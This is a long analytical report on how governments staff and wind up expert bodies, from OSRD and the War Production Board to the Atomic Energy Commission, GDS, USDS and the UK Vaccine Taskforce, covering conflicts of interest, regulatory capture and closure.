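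Agency staff are more likely to cooperate with a team their agency has invited. GDS had a veto, and departments complained that its approval process was long and its assessors' judgements unpredictable. A veto is also better at preventing bad work than at producing good work. GDS could reject a department's plan to build its own identity system, but this did not make Verify better at matching records.

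Control over spending had not saved Verify, and an American identity service also ran into trouble, even though its customers were willing. In 2017, 18F and USDS launched Login.gov, a single account for federal services, which agencies paid to use. GSA's inspector general reported in March 2023 that GSA had misled these agencies about whether Login.gov met a federal standard for checking identity, and had billed them more than $10 million.

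Maude argues that a central team should not charge departments for its work, because charging makes the team a supplier and the department a customer who can refuse. He would instead divide the cost among departments as a head-office expense. This would have removed 18F's problem with unbilled time, but also one of the few signals of whether anyone wanted the work. A government could combine the methods by paying for the experts centrally and offering help before it uses the veto. GDS was moving in this direction by 2017, when it began reviewing departments' plans for the next 18 months instead of waiting for individual requests.

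### Websites and science

Building a government website is much easier than designing a reactor or a vaccine. GDS and USDS used methods that technology companies had already developed, and could hire people with years of experience using them. They also found out about mistakes quickly. When a test version of GOV.UK gave Easter Monday as a Tuesday, a user reported the error and the team corrected it. By contrast, NASA's engineers had to wait for a launch to learn whether they had fixed a Ranger probe, and the first six probes failed.

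The two services are good evidence about how governments can hire experts and what authority those experts need, but poor evidence that a government can answer a question to which nobody knows the answer. GDS's Verify programme came closest to tackling such a question, because in 2011 it was unclear whether private companies could confirm the identities of most of the population online. GDS planned as though they could, and continued for years after the results showed otherwise. OSRD's short research contracts had guarded against this kind of persistence.

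## Depending on industry for expertise

GDS and USDS could recruit programmers who were willing to leave their company jobs. Recruiting is harder when the people a government needs are running the firms it must buy from or supervise. In the Second World War, the United States reorganised its factories with the help of executives who stayed on company pay. In 2020, it recruited the scientific leader of its vaccine programme from the board of a vaccine company it was already funding.

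### Four kinds of dependence

A government in a hurry turns to these firms because they already have what it would need years to build. It may need their people, since few others have run a steelworks or a large drug trial, or their data, such as test results and production costs that nobody outside the company has seen. It may need their facilities, as OSRD needed drug companies' plants to make penicillin. It may also rely on their judgement of what is safe or possible, for example when a manufacturer says its factory cannot switch to making tanks.

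The UK Vaccine Taskforce depended on industry in all four ways. It asked drug companies for data on their vaccines, and the National Audit Office found that some replied slowly and a few never did. It could reduce its dependence on other organisations' facilities by spending money, and it committed £42 million to reserve a facility for putting vaccines into vials and £127 million to buy, convert and run a factory. Dependence on a company's judgement is harder to notice, because officials who cannot do a calculation themselves may not realise that the answer depends on the company's assumptions. AI companies have additional leverage over the institutes that test their models, because the companies control access to the models.

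Regulatory capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. It can look like ignorance, since in both cases officials accept what companies tell them. But when better information arrives, officials who were ignorant will usually change their minds, while captured officials tend to explain the information away or keep it quiet. Hiring experts helps with ignorance, but it can make capture worse if the experts come from the industry and expect to go back to it.

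A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect someone's official decisions, whether or not it does. OSRD's leaders had one when they funded their own universities.

### The dollar-a-year men

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry and share out scarce materials. It inherited many executives from an earlier agency, the Office of Production Management. The government paid them a dollar a year or nothing, while they were "still drawing industry's thousands", as Time put it. Unlike most civil servants, they knew which factories could make what, which parts would run short and whom to ask for them.

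A Senate committee led by Harry Truman began investigating the defence programme in March 1941. On 15 January 1942 it published a report that criticised the dollar-a-year men. *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (Glotzer, 1942), an article in a Trotskyist magazine, quotes the main passages.

The committee argued that these men had to approve every important contract, so the contracts had to fit their ideas about business. This argument did not depend on anyone having taken a bribe. In its view, men from large companies would naturally think that only large companies could do the work, and that there was no time to deal with small ones. They would not expect metal producers to build extra capacity that might depress profits after the war, even if the government paid for it. They would also see nothing wrong in a company using its existing plants for civilian goods while the government paid for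 new ones to make weapons. The committee thought they held these opinions "subconsciously".

The report also contained evidence of profiteering. Producers of copper, lead and zinc had delayed increasing output until they got higher prices. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* adds that the committee found Standard Oil and the aluminium company Alcoa had slowed the development of substitutes or created artificial shortages. These firms took advantage of the government's dependence on their facilities, but they could have done so whoever worked in Washington, so the findings are weak evidence against the dollar-a-year men.

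There is better evidence that some of these executives delayed the conversion of factories to war work. Robert Guthrie, a businessman at the board, resigned on 14 March 1942 over the slow conversion of the refrigerator, radio, carpet and other industries. ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of an official history from 1946, recounts that the board's own Planning Committee in effect agreed with him on important points. Many orders restricting civilian production followed, and many of the "business as usual" executives left. On 21 April the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, said that conversion would be complete by the end of May. If conversion could move that fast in April, some of the earlier delay was probably avoidable.

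However, the armed services caused much of the confusion in 1942. They placed more than $100 billion of contracts in six months, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. The army and navy, not the board, signed the contracts, and they gave too many to large companies. Military buyers thus shared the preference for big firms that the committee blamed on dollar-a-year men.

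The committee wanted the government to pay the men a salary and make them cut their financial ties with their companies. Nelson refused. He told the senators on 28 January that he needed the men's knowledge of business and, according to the Truman Library, that the committee was frightening away others like them. He did not think they would give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year. Glotzer objected that changing who paid the men would achieve little, because the committee itself had said their opinions came from their careers.

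Nelson relied on other safeguards. Nobody could make decisions involving his own company or head the branch for an industry he had just left. Nelson also left contracting with the army and navy, partly because he expected heavy criticism if businessmen held that power. The board set up more than 750 committees of company representatives, but they could only advise and received no confidential information. Inside the board, the Office of Civilian Supply pushed for faster conversion and often challenged the industry branches.

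The rule about branch heads left many branches under someone who knew little or nothing about the industry, according to ibiblio's history. The rule about decisions involving a man's own company did less harm, but it did not address the committee's main complaint, since an executive from one large steel company could still favour large steel companies in general. The government did not apply even these limits everywhere, and relied on the organised oil and railway industries to run themselves for the war.

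### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and also to license the stations and protect the public from accidents. These jobs could conflict, but at first there was a practical case for combining them, because there was no industry to regulate yet and most people who understood reactors already worked for the commission or its contractors.

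The commission had far more expertise than the War Production Board. It needed industry mainly for money, sites and factories, but the manufacturers also supplied detailed designs and much of the safety analysis. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover. Drug companies used similar bargaining power in 2020. The National Audit Office reported that many of them asked Britain for protection against all legal claims, and that ministers rejected complete immunity but agreed to cover a range of specific circumstances.

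The conflict between the commission's two jobs appeared early. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build a new type of reactor, later called Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers thought there was not yet enough evidence that it could run safely there. The commission at first kept their report from the public. It allowed construction to start, arguing that the companies would have to prove the reactor safe before they could operate it. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit. In October 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

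Letting the companies start building was defensible, since they were risking their own money on a reactor they might never be allowed to run. Withholding the advice was harder to defend, and the commission later did something similar. In 1964 and 1965 its experts updated an estimate of the damage from the worst possible reactor accident. The new figures were more alarming than the old ones, and the commission did not release the work until 1973. This was closer to capture than to ignorance, because the commission had the information and kept it quiet. But the commission acted this way because Congress had asked it to create the industry and most of its leaders believed in nuclear power, not because the industry had taken over a neutral regulator.

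The most damaging dispute concerned the emergency cooling system, which floods a reactor's core with water if a main pipe breaks. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors several times larger than those already running, which made this system more important. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that manufacturers used to show that a real system would work, but they did not prove that it would fail, because the apparatus was much simpler than a real reactor.

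The commission issued temporary rules in 1971 and opened public hearings in January 1972. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted some of the calculations, and the commission tightened the rules at the end of 1973. The engineers had been in a weak position because the division that developed reactors also controlled funding for safety research, and its managers prioritized a new type of reactor.

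No accident at a licensed power station is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation while the commission existed. The harms critics could demonstrate were late safety research, withheld information and a loss of public trust. Larger claims, such as the claim that the commission had licensed reactors likely to suffer a catastrophe, remained unproven.

Congress and the commission had tried to separate regulation from promotion without splitting the agency. In 1957 Congress gave the safety advisers legal status and required them to report publicly on each power reactor. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the promotional work, but the same five commissioners still headed both sides.

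In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that abolished the commission. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research and the weapons programme. The conflict was one reason for the split, and the oil crisis was another, because it led Congress and the president to want a single agency for research on all kinds of energy.

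The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was split from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, inherited that agency's regulatory staff and still got much of its data from the companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator retained some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power. The split had made it easier to hold regulators responsible for safety alone, but four years later their habits had not fully changed.

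### Private interests in the vaccine programmes

The National Audit Office reported that by December 2020, 38 people in the UK Vaccine Taskforce, which had about 200 posts, had registered at least one conflict of interest. The business department's personnel staff shared the register with the taskforce's programme office every week. The auditors did not describe the conflicts or say whether anyone had to stay out of a decision.

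Bingham told the Covid-19 inquiry that, as far as she knew, everyone in the taskforce had their interests reviewed in the same way and nobody was involved with a Covid-19 vaccine company. Her account could be consistent with the auditors' figure, since people might have registered interests such as a former employer or shares in a supplier. But we can learn little from the number alone about whether the conflicts were serious.

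Much more is known about Bingham's own interests, mainly from her evidence. She remained a managing partner of SV Health Investors, which builds and invests in biotechnology companies. GlaxoSmithKline, which was developing a vaccine with Sanofi, had been a founding investor in a dementia fund that SV managed. Patrick Vallance, who approved her nomination to the taskforce's advisory board, had run research at GlaxoSmithKline and sat on the fund's scientific board. Bingham's husband was a Treasury minister. She had also been at university with Boris Johnson, but said she would not call their relationship very close.

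An official from the health department examined Bingham's interests before her appointment, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She left the board of one biotechnology company and an advisory board for companies spun out of Oxford University. SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was in the post. A publicly listed trust it managed also stopped buying or selling vaccine shares in 2020 and for 12 months after she left. According to Bingham, this prevented the trust from keeping its holdings in line with the market when vaccine companies made up a large part of the market.

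There is no evidence that these interests changed what Britain bought. By December 2020 the taskforce still had only a non-binding agreement with Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline. Ministers approved every contract, and a separate regulator decided which vaccines people could receive. The *Boardman Review of Government Procurement in the COVID-19 pandemic* found no sign that favouritism had decided any contract in five emergency programmes, including vaccines. But the review relied mainly on interviews with people who had worked on the programmes, and Boardman stressed that it was not a forensic investigation. It also found that records, including those of conflicts of interest, were incomplete, so it could easily have missed a problem.

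The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had weaker safeguards for its chief adviser. Moncef Slaoui had led GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine business until 2017 and was on Moderna's board when the government chose him in May 2020. He had developed vaccines and taken them through trials and into production, which hardly anyone in government had done.

The government hired Slaoui as a contractor for one dollar. If he had been an employee, a criminal law would have barred him from decisions affecting companies in which he had a financial interest, and he would probably have had to disclose his finances publicly. He left Moderna's board but still held options on its shares. Three days after his appointment was announced, the shares jumped on early trial results, and his options were worth about $12 million. After criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren and others, he sold his interest in the company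 and promised to donate to cancer research the value it had gained since his appointment. He kept about $10 million of GlaxoSmithKline shares, which he described as his retirement savings.

In July Warp Speed agreed to pay Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline up to $2.1 billion. Critics could reasonably object that Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief adviser, stood to gain, but they did not show that he had improperly influenced the award. Warp Speed backed six vaccines, and the government had promised Moderna up to $483 million in April, before Slaoui arrived. The results do not suggest favouritism either. Moderna's vaccine was about 94% effective in its main trial, while Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline had to delay theirs because it produced too weak an immune response in older people. Still, without full disclosure, the public had to take Slaoui's word about his other investments.

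### Were conflicted experts better than none?

Nelson defended the dollar-a-year men by arguing that the country could not organise war production without them. Boardman made a similar case for the outsiders who led the pandemic programmes, and thought a mixed team of experts and civil servants worked best under leaders who knew the industry.

Good evidence supports the part of this defence that concerns people. Before Bingham arrived, the Vaccine Taskforce relied on consultants who knew little about vaccines. Her team's correct prediction about Moderna's deliveries depended on experience of drug manufacturing. When Nelson kept executives from running the branches for their own industries, he lost some of the knowledge he had recruited them for.

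But a government could also hire experts and require them to give up more. The Truman Committee proposed this in 1942, and Nelson never found out how many of his men would have accepted a salary. Bingham accepted costly restrictions on her firm, though her job was unpaid and lasted about six months, and she could return to the firm afterwards. A permanent regulator could not ask its staff to freeze their investments for an entire career. Slaoui said he would have turned the job down if he had to sell his GlaxoSmithKline shares, so Warp Speed could have lost its chief adviser under strict rules. But publishing a list of his investments would have done the programme almost no harm.

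The defence is more convincing when other people can check the expert's work. A biased adviser on vaccines could have wasted a lot of money, but could not have made a useless vaccine pass a trial with tens of thousands of participants and then satisfy a separate regulator. Companies ran the trials, but independent committees monitored the results. The War Production Board had no equivalent test. When an executive decided that a refrigerator factory was not ready to convert, nothing visibly failed, and only a resignation made the delay a public issue.

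Boardman suggested ways to increase scrutiny without slowing down appointments. A government could publish the expert's appointment letter, setting out their powers and whom they answer to, and have a senior civil servant work alongside them. Nick Elliott already filled that role at the Vaccine Taskforce. Boardman also wanted a quick, formal method for appointing expert leaders, with checks on fairness and conflicts of interest.

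The defence does not excuse the Atomic Energy Commission, which had experts who did not work for the manufacturers. Its advisers questioned the Detroit reactor, and researchers at its laboratories questioned emergency cooling, but the commissioners who had to decide how to respond were also responsible for the industry's growth.

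## Closing, keeping or converting an emergency body

Most of the outside experts in these programmes expected their posts to be temporary. Vannevar Bush's scientists had universities to return to, Donald Nelson's executives were still on company payrolls, and Kate Bingham had agreed to serve for six months. When an emergency passed, the government had to decide what to do with the organisation they left behind. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, within three months of Japan's surrender. Other bodies took longer to close, and some are still operating.

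### Bush closes OSRD

Bush gave President Roosevelt a plan for winding up OSRD in August 1944, a year before the war ended. In June 1945 the new president, Harry Truman, asked for OSRD to continue in peacetime until a permanent military research agency was set up. Bush refused four days later, in a letter quoted in National Academies Press' *The Postwar Organization of Science*. He had told Roosevelt and Congress that OSRD would end with the war, and its leading scientists had volunteered without pay on that understanding. He thought the most important obstacle was the law on conflicts of interest, which on some readings would practically prevent an agency that awarded contracts from using unpaid volunteers.

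The historian Andrew Jewett gives Bush a more tactical motive in *Office of Scientific Research and Development* (2018). He writes that Bush overrode colleagues who wanted to keep OSRD because he hoped that closing it would make the need for a peacetime science agency more obvious. Bush could have had both motives, since the same letter called for a permanent civilian agency. But if closing OSRD was a tactic, it worked slowly, because no replacement was ready.

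In November 1944 the secretaries of war and the navy tried to fill this gap by asking the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to set up a Research Board for National Security. The board hoped to start with about $17 million of research. In March 1945 the budget director, Harold Smith, warned Roosevelt that a board under the Academy would not be responsible to any part of the government. Roosevelt barred the armed services from funding it, and Truman upheld the ban. The board remained as an adviser until the services disbanded it in March 1946. Smith's objection was sound, and the Bell Report later relied on the same principle, but the ban left military research without a civilian body to direct it.

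OSRD's work therefore went to whichever agencies had the legal power and the will to take it. In 1944 Congress gave the Public Health Service very broad authority to make research grants. That August Rolla Dyer, who ran the service's National Institute of Health (now the National Institutes of Health, or NIH), offered to take over OSRD's medical contracts. A year later OSRD's medical committee met to decide what to do with contracts worth about $2.1 million. It set aside roughly two-thirds by value, mostly for the science foundation that Bush expected Congress to create. Although the army took some of the rest, one member liked to recall that nobody but Dyer had bid for it, according to Fredrickson in *Biomedical Science and the Culture Warp*. On 1 January 1946 Bush transferred 42 medical contracts to the Public Health Service and 23 to the army's surgeon general.

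Most of NIH's own advisers opposed taking on research grants because they thought the work would be too great a burden and better suited to the planned foundation. Dyer went ahead anyway and set up panels of outside scientists to judge proposals. OSRD had used similar panels, and several of the same people served on both. NIH's research grants grew from about $4 million in the 1947 fiscal year to $203 million in 1960.

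The navy acted almost as early. Truman signed the law creating the Office of Naval Research on 1 August 1946. Under its contracts, university scientists could propose their own basic research and publish the results, which made military money much easier for universities to accept. The navy also took over the contract for the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had developed the proximity fuze. MIT's Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, but the university kept part of its staff and equipment in a new electronics laboratory.

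Truman as well as Congress contributed to the long delay in creating a science foundation. Both houses passed a bill in the summer of 1947, but Truman vetoed it because a part-time board, not the president, would have chosen the director. The National Science Foundation was not created until 1950, more than two years after OSRD closed. Truman (1947), *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, ended OSRD on 31 December 1947 and transferred its remaining staff, contracts and records to the new military establishment for liquidation.

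The United States lost little research capacity when the Office of Scientific Research and Development closed, because the scientists worked for universities and companies, which also owned most of the laboratories. But it lost a civilian office that could survey all military research and decide what was worth doing. Truman might not have been able to save the office even if its director, Vannevar Bush, had agreed to stay, since the volunteers who staffed it were already leaving.

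### Bletchley Park becomes GCHQ

Britain kept its codebreakers after the Second World War. In 1944, Gordon Welchman and two colleagues were already writing proposals for a peacetime agency. In 1946 the Government Code and Cypher School officially became the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and moved from Bletchley to Eastcote, in north-west London. It moved to Cheltenham in the early 1950s and is still there.

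Most of the nearly 9,000 wartime staff left, including almost all the naval women who had run the bombes. GCHQ was still several times larger than the agency had been in 1939, when it had about 200 people. Edward Travis remained in charge until 1952. Hugh Alexander, one of the four codebreakers who had written to Churchill, came back and led GCHQ's codebreaking for about twenty years. Alan Turing and Welchman left. The agency dismantled most of its Colossus computers but took two to Eastcote and used at least one until about 1960. It also kept its wartime partnership with the Americans, which a secret agreement made permanent in March 1946.

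GCHQ had advantages OSRD lacked. The agency had existed since 1919 and had grown during the war, so ministers did not have to invent a peacetime role for it. Soviet messages replaced German ones as the main target. GCHQ could also offer careers, whereas OSRD had promised its scientists that they could leave.

### The Vaccine Taskforce is wound up

The Vaccine Taskforce's leaders lost their influence well before it closed. Clive Dix took over from Bingham as chair in December 2020. Dix (2025), *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD*, recalls that Madelaine McTernan, by then the taskforce's director general, sent him a draft letter of appointment that essentially limited him to chairing meetings. Bingham's letter had given her sign-off on all the taskforce's business. Dix wanted similar powers and a direct line to a minister, but never got a letter he could accept. He also objected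 strongly to a decision made without him to buy millions of doses from India. He resigned in April 2021.

The taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments that August and closed in September 2022. The following month, vaccine buying became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). The Office for Life Sciences, a small unit shared between two departments, took over efforts to build up vaccine manufacturing in Britain. Vaccine buying was the function that had worked best, and most complaints are about manufacturing and relations with the drug industry.

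In 2020 ministers paid to enlarge the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a vaccine factory being built in Oxfordshire. The not-for-profit company building it had received £65 million of public money in 2018 and got about £140 million more during the pandemic. By the time the centre was nearly ready, large drug companies were making billions of doses, and the government said it no longer needed the centre's emergency capacity. Catalent, an American manufacturer, bought the unfinished site in April 2022. According to The Chemical Engineer's *UK’s state-backed vaccine manufacturing centre sold*, Catalent promised to invest up to $160 million and expected to employ more than 400 people. It later mothballed the site. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* cites an official's evidence that the government apparently got back about £80 million.

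Bingham said she was "baffled" by the sale, according to The Independent's *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*. She first blamed inexperienced officials, but by November 2022 she suspected "actually deliberate government policy", as quoted in The National's *Dame Kate Bingham condemns Britain's loss of Covid innovation* (2022). She offered no direct evidence of such a policy. There was a case for selling, because an idle factory costs money every year, but the government could have kept a stake or required the buyer to keep the site ready for emergencies. Instead, the country ended up without the factory or most of the money.

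The argument over Valneva, which made a whole-virus vaccine at Livingston in Scotland, is more evenly balanced. Ministers cancelled its contract for 60 million doses in September 2021, when, according to Dix, the vaccine's main trial was weeks from completion. The regulator approved the vaccine the following April. After losing the contract, Valneva stopped production, mothballed the site and laid off many of its staff. Sajid Javid, the health secretary at the time, told the Covid-19 inquiry that he cancelled the contract on advice that the vaccine did not work well as a third dose. Jonathan Van-Tam, then the deputy chief medical officer, thought its results less impressive than those of the vaccines already in use.

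Ministers may have been right that Britain did not need these doses, but the contract had also been paying for a factory that could make a different type of vaccine in a future pandemic. Their stated reasons had little to do with the factory. Dix says other companies disapproved of how the government had treated Valneva.

Dix believes that Britain is less prepared now than it was before Covid-19, but he is not a neutral source, because he negotiated with Valneva himself and left after a dispute with officials. He also says he does not know whether the UK Health Security Agency has consulted the taskforce's industry experts. The government's review does not establish whether he is right, because it covers manufacturing only as part of the original pandemic response and leaves the long-term results to a separate evaluation. It lists more than £405 million of investment in manufacturing and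 a partnership with Moderna, whose British centre will make only mRNA vaccines. In January 2025 AstraZeneca abandoned a planned expansion of its vaccine plant near Liverpool.

In December 2020, Bingham and Dix proposed a permanent national vaccine agency to keep up relations with companies and prepare factories. The report containing their proposal became public only in January 2024, and Dix understood that McTernan had blocked it. When Hallett published the inquiry's findings on vaccines in April 2026, she warned that Britain must not allow the capability it had at the start of the pandemic "to wither". She proposed a panel of experts to oversee preparedness, but it would be much smaller than the agency Bingham and Dix wanted.

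### The digital services under new management

On 20 January 2025 President Trump repurposed the US Digital Service, renaming it the US DOGE Service and moving it out of the budget office to stand alone within the Executive Office of the President. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a campaign to cut federal staff, spending and regulation, led at first by the businessman Elon Musk. Trump also created a temporary organisation inside the service, due to expire on 4 July 2026. The old service had mostly needed an agency's invitation to work with it, but Trump ordered agencies to give the renamed service full access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

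Most of the old staff soon left. According to the Wikipedia article *US federal agencies targeted by DOGE*, a third of those remaining resigned in protest in February 2025. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) counted 127 people with the title of digital services expert or consultant, of whom 20 were still in their posts in mid-January 2026. Some of the 84% who left would have gone anyway, but if everyone had served a two-year tour and start dates had been evenly spread, about half would have left within a year.

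The service then began to grow again. Defense One (2025) reported that in November 2025 the government's personnel chief said DOGE no longer had centralised leadership. By January the service was advertising for people to do a "tour of civic duty", according to Nextgov's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026). In April one of its directors said that it had about 90 employees and was now focused on helping agencies with technology, as FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026) reported. The temporary organisation expired on schedule in July, but the service continued, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) reported that DOGE's people were still embedded across the government. The service is doing something like its original job again, with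 mostly different people, and will have to persuade agencies to trust a name that many of their employees associate with layoffs.

The General Services Administration, which had founded 18F, abolished it at the start of March 2025 and told the unit's staff that their work was not critical.

The Government Digital Service declined more gradually after Francis Maude and Mike Bracken left in 2015. In 2021 the government gave responsibility for digital strategy, standards and spending controls to a new Central Digital and Data Office, leaving the Government Digital Service mainly with shared products such as GOV.UK. The service closed Verify in 2023 and built a replacement, One Login. In 2025 the government merged the two organisations again, along with a team that built AI tools, and kept the name Government Digital Service. GOV.UK survived these changes because departments and the public used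 it every day. The spending veto was easier to lose because it worked only while a minister was willing to use it against colleagues.

### Why some bodies were easier to lose

Short appointments explain part of the pattern, because many of the experts in OSRD, the Vaccine Taskforce and the US Digital Service were always going to leave within a few years. NIH avoided this loss because it did not need to employ OSRD's medical advisers, who could judge grant proposals part-time while working at their universities.

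A powerful sponsor is also hard to replace. Bush had worked easily with Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, but complained that he never had a comfortable relationship with Truman. That September, Truman sent Congress a message on science without consulting Bush. Dix had the same title as Bingham but not the same access to ministers. After Maude left, the Government Digital Service had a larger budget but less power over departments.

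Emergency funding can end when the emergency ends. The Vaccine Taskforce's first budget drew on the Treasury's reserve, and most of the public money for the Oxfordshire centre came as a pandemic measure. NIH avoided this problem almost by accident. The budget office was willing to transfer money for OSRD's medical contracts for a year, but a House committee insisted that NIH ask for it openly. Dyer had to defend the grants before Congress in April 1946, and they became a regular part of NIH's budget.

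The legal basis of a body affects how easily a new government can change it.

| Body | How it was created | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OSRD | Executive order, 1941 | Closed by executive order, 1947 |
| War Production Board | Executive order, 1942 | Closed by executive order, 1945 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Act of Congress, 1946 | Abolished by act of Congress, 1974 |
| NASA | Act of Congress, 1958 | Still operating |
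| US Digital Service | White House decision, 2014 | Converted by executive order, 2025 |
| 18F | Agency decision, 2014 | Abolished by the same agency, 2025 |
| Government Digital Service | Set up by ministers, 2011 | Merged by ministers, 2025 |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Government decision, 2020 | Closed by the government, 2022 |

A president could close or convert an American emergency body without asking Congress if the body had no statute of its own. Abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission required a new law, which also had to assign the commission's work to other bodies. Its main laboratories passed to the Department of Energy in 1977 and are still running.

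But an emergency body can last without a statute. GCHQ had none until 1994, and for much of the time before then the government did not publicly admit what the agency did. GCHQ lasted because ministers and military commanders wanted its reports in peacetime too.

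## How long each took, and what weaker programmes show

Most of these bodies took between about one and five years to become good at their best-known work, and had done that work before a government closed or reorganised them. The table counts months from each founding decision to dependable performance, with the quickest first. For bodies with several jobs, it covers the one in brackets.

| Body | Founding decision | Months to first useful result | Months to dependable performance | Inherited capacity |
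|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | March 2020 | 4 | about 12 | Little of its own, but companies had already begun work on the vaccines it bought |
| Government Digital Service (GOV.UK) | November 2010 | 8 | 23 | Directgov and its staff |
| OSRD (microwave radar) | June 1940 | 18 to 24 | about 36 | Britain's magnetron and earlier American radar research |
| Atomic Energy Commission (bombs) | August 1946 | at most 23 | about 36 | The Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories, staff and designs |
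| NASA (human spaceflight) | March 1958 | 25, for a weather satellite | about 48 | The NACA's laboratories and staff, and later several military space teams |
| Bletchley Park (Enigma) | 1937 | about 36 | about 60 | An existing codebreaking agency, Polish methods and a replica Enigma |
| US Digital Service | August 2014 | at most 24 | unknown | Mikey Dickerson's experience of repairing HealthCare.gov |

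Some of these figures depend on judgement. This report treats the Vaccine Taskforce's July 2020 agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech as its first useful result, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology prefers to count to the first injection, eight months after the taskforce was formed. Supply became steady a few months later.

The Government Digital Service's dates are those of its petitions site and GOV.UK. OSRD's figures cover only radar, its largest programme. The first figure runs to the delivery of the first microwave sets, and the second runs to their regular use against submarines. NASA's second figure runs to the orbital flights of 1962, not to its later success with lunar probes.

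The Atomic Energy Commission inherited a few bombs and kept adding to them, so its first useful result could be dated to 1947. The latest reasonable date is mid-1948, when the stockpile had clearly grown. Its second figure, the time it took to become dependable, runs to the factory-designed bombs of 1949. For the US Digital Service, the time to a first useful result is based only on the satisfaction that agencies had reported to auditors by August 2016, and there is no good measure of when the service became dependable.

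Bletchley Park looks slow partly because its time is counted from peacetime, starting with a list of people to call up later. From the outbreak of war, Bletchley took about 12 months to produce a first useful result and about 37 to become dependable, similar to OSRD and the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Starting the clock with the inherited work

The order changes if each body's time includes the earlier work by others that it took over or bought. Polish mathematicians started on Enigma in 1932, ten years before Bletchley's best period. Gross and Sampat trace the American bomb to a secret committee that President Roosevelt set up in 1939 at the urging of Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, ten years before the commission's factory-designed weapons. Engineers at Langley began studying human spaceflight in 1952, ten years before NASA could do it regularly. The American armed forces had experimented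 with radar in the 1930s, so OSRD's radar also took roughly a decade.

If earlier work is counted, the Vaccine Taskforce drops from first place to near the bottom. Moderna was almost ten years old when the pandemic began, so a steady supply of vaccines took about 11 years from its founding, and some of the research was much older. The Government Digital Service probably moves to the top, since it built on only a few years of work at Directgov.

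The fivefold gap between the quickest and slowest bodies therefore almost disappears among those doing difficult science. Their similar times, all about ten years, partly reflect an arbitrary choice of which earlier work to count. Counting from the NACA's foundation in 1915 would give NASA 47 years, and counting from the British codebreaking agency's in 1919 would give Bletchley 23. But the Vaccine Taskforce's 12 months clearly measure how fast a government learned to choose and buy vaccines, and are little guide to how fast anyone can develop them.

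The table also leaves out most failures. If nearly every emergency programme has a powerful sponsor and plenty of money, the successful ones will have both too, whether or not these helped. German codebreaking is a limited comparison for Bletchley, because it was done under a different government and the task was different. The Vaccine Taskforce has a closer comparison, because the same government ran two other large programmes against the same disease.

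### Treatments for Covid

The government gave vaccines and treatments to separate taskforces, although the work overlapped and one team could have done both. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it kept treatments out of the Vaccine Taskforce so that the taskforce's leaders could concentrate on one objective. The Therapeutics Taskforce worked from the health department. Its director told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that they had spent almost twenty years in the civil service, most recently working on Britain's exit from the European Union. The director had joined the taskforce as a volunteer on 2 April 2020, initially for three months.

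In spring 2021 the UK government added an Antivirals Taskforce to find drugs that people could take at home soon after infection. The goal was to have at least two effective treatments that year. Gray, a former drug company executive, chaired the taskforce from May 2021 to April 2022 (Gray, 2025).

Sajid Javid, who became health secretary in June 2021, told the inquiry that vaccines had an almost unlimited budget while antivirals had no overall budget. He had to ask the Treasury to approve each purchase, and Treasury officials questioned the medical case. Gray was frustrated by how long approval took, and the Treasury approved far fewer doses than Gray had recommended.

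The barrister for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group representing people at high risk from Covid, described the treatments programme as slower and more bureaucratic at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing on 31 January 2025. The group had a clear interest in treatments, since vaccines often work poorly in people with weak immune systems. But Clive Dix, Kate Bingham's former deputy, also told the inquiry that there was less enthusiasm for treatments, especially antivirals. The taskforce eventually bought two antivirals, but one, Paxlovid, was unsuitable for many of the patients who most needed it because it reacts badly with drugs they commonly take.

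The treatments programme had one major success. In June 2020, almost six months before Britain approved a vaccine, the RECOVERY trial found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. Hallett cites estimates that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many had hoped would help, did not work. The trial produced results quickly because NHS hospitals could enrol thousands of patients in one study. Hallett counts the therapeutics taskforces among the approaches that worked.

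The government suspended other trials to find enough patients and staff for RECOVERY. This left fewer patients for ACCORD, a set of smaller trials of less proven drugs, so Britain did better at testing existing medicines than at developing new ones. The programme seems weak on antivirals and preventive drugs, but not on treatment as a whole.

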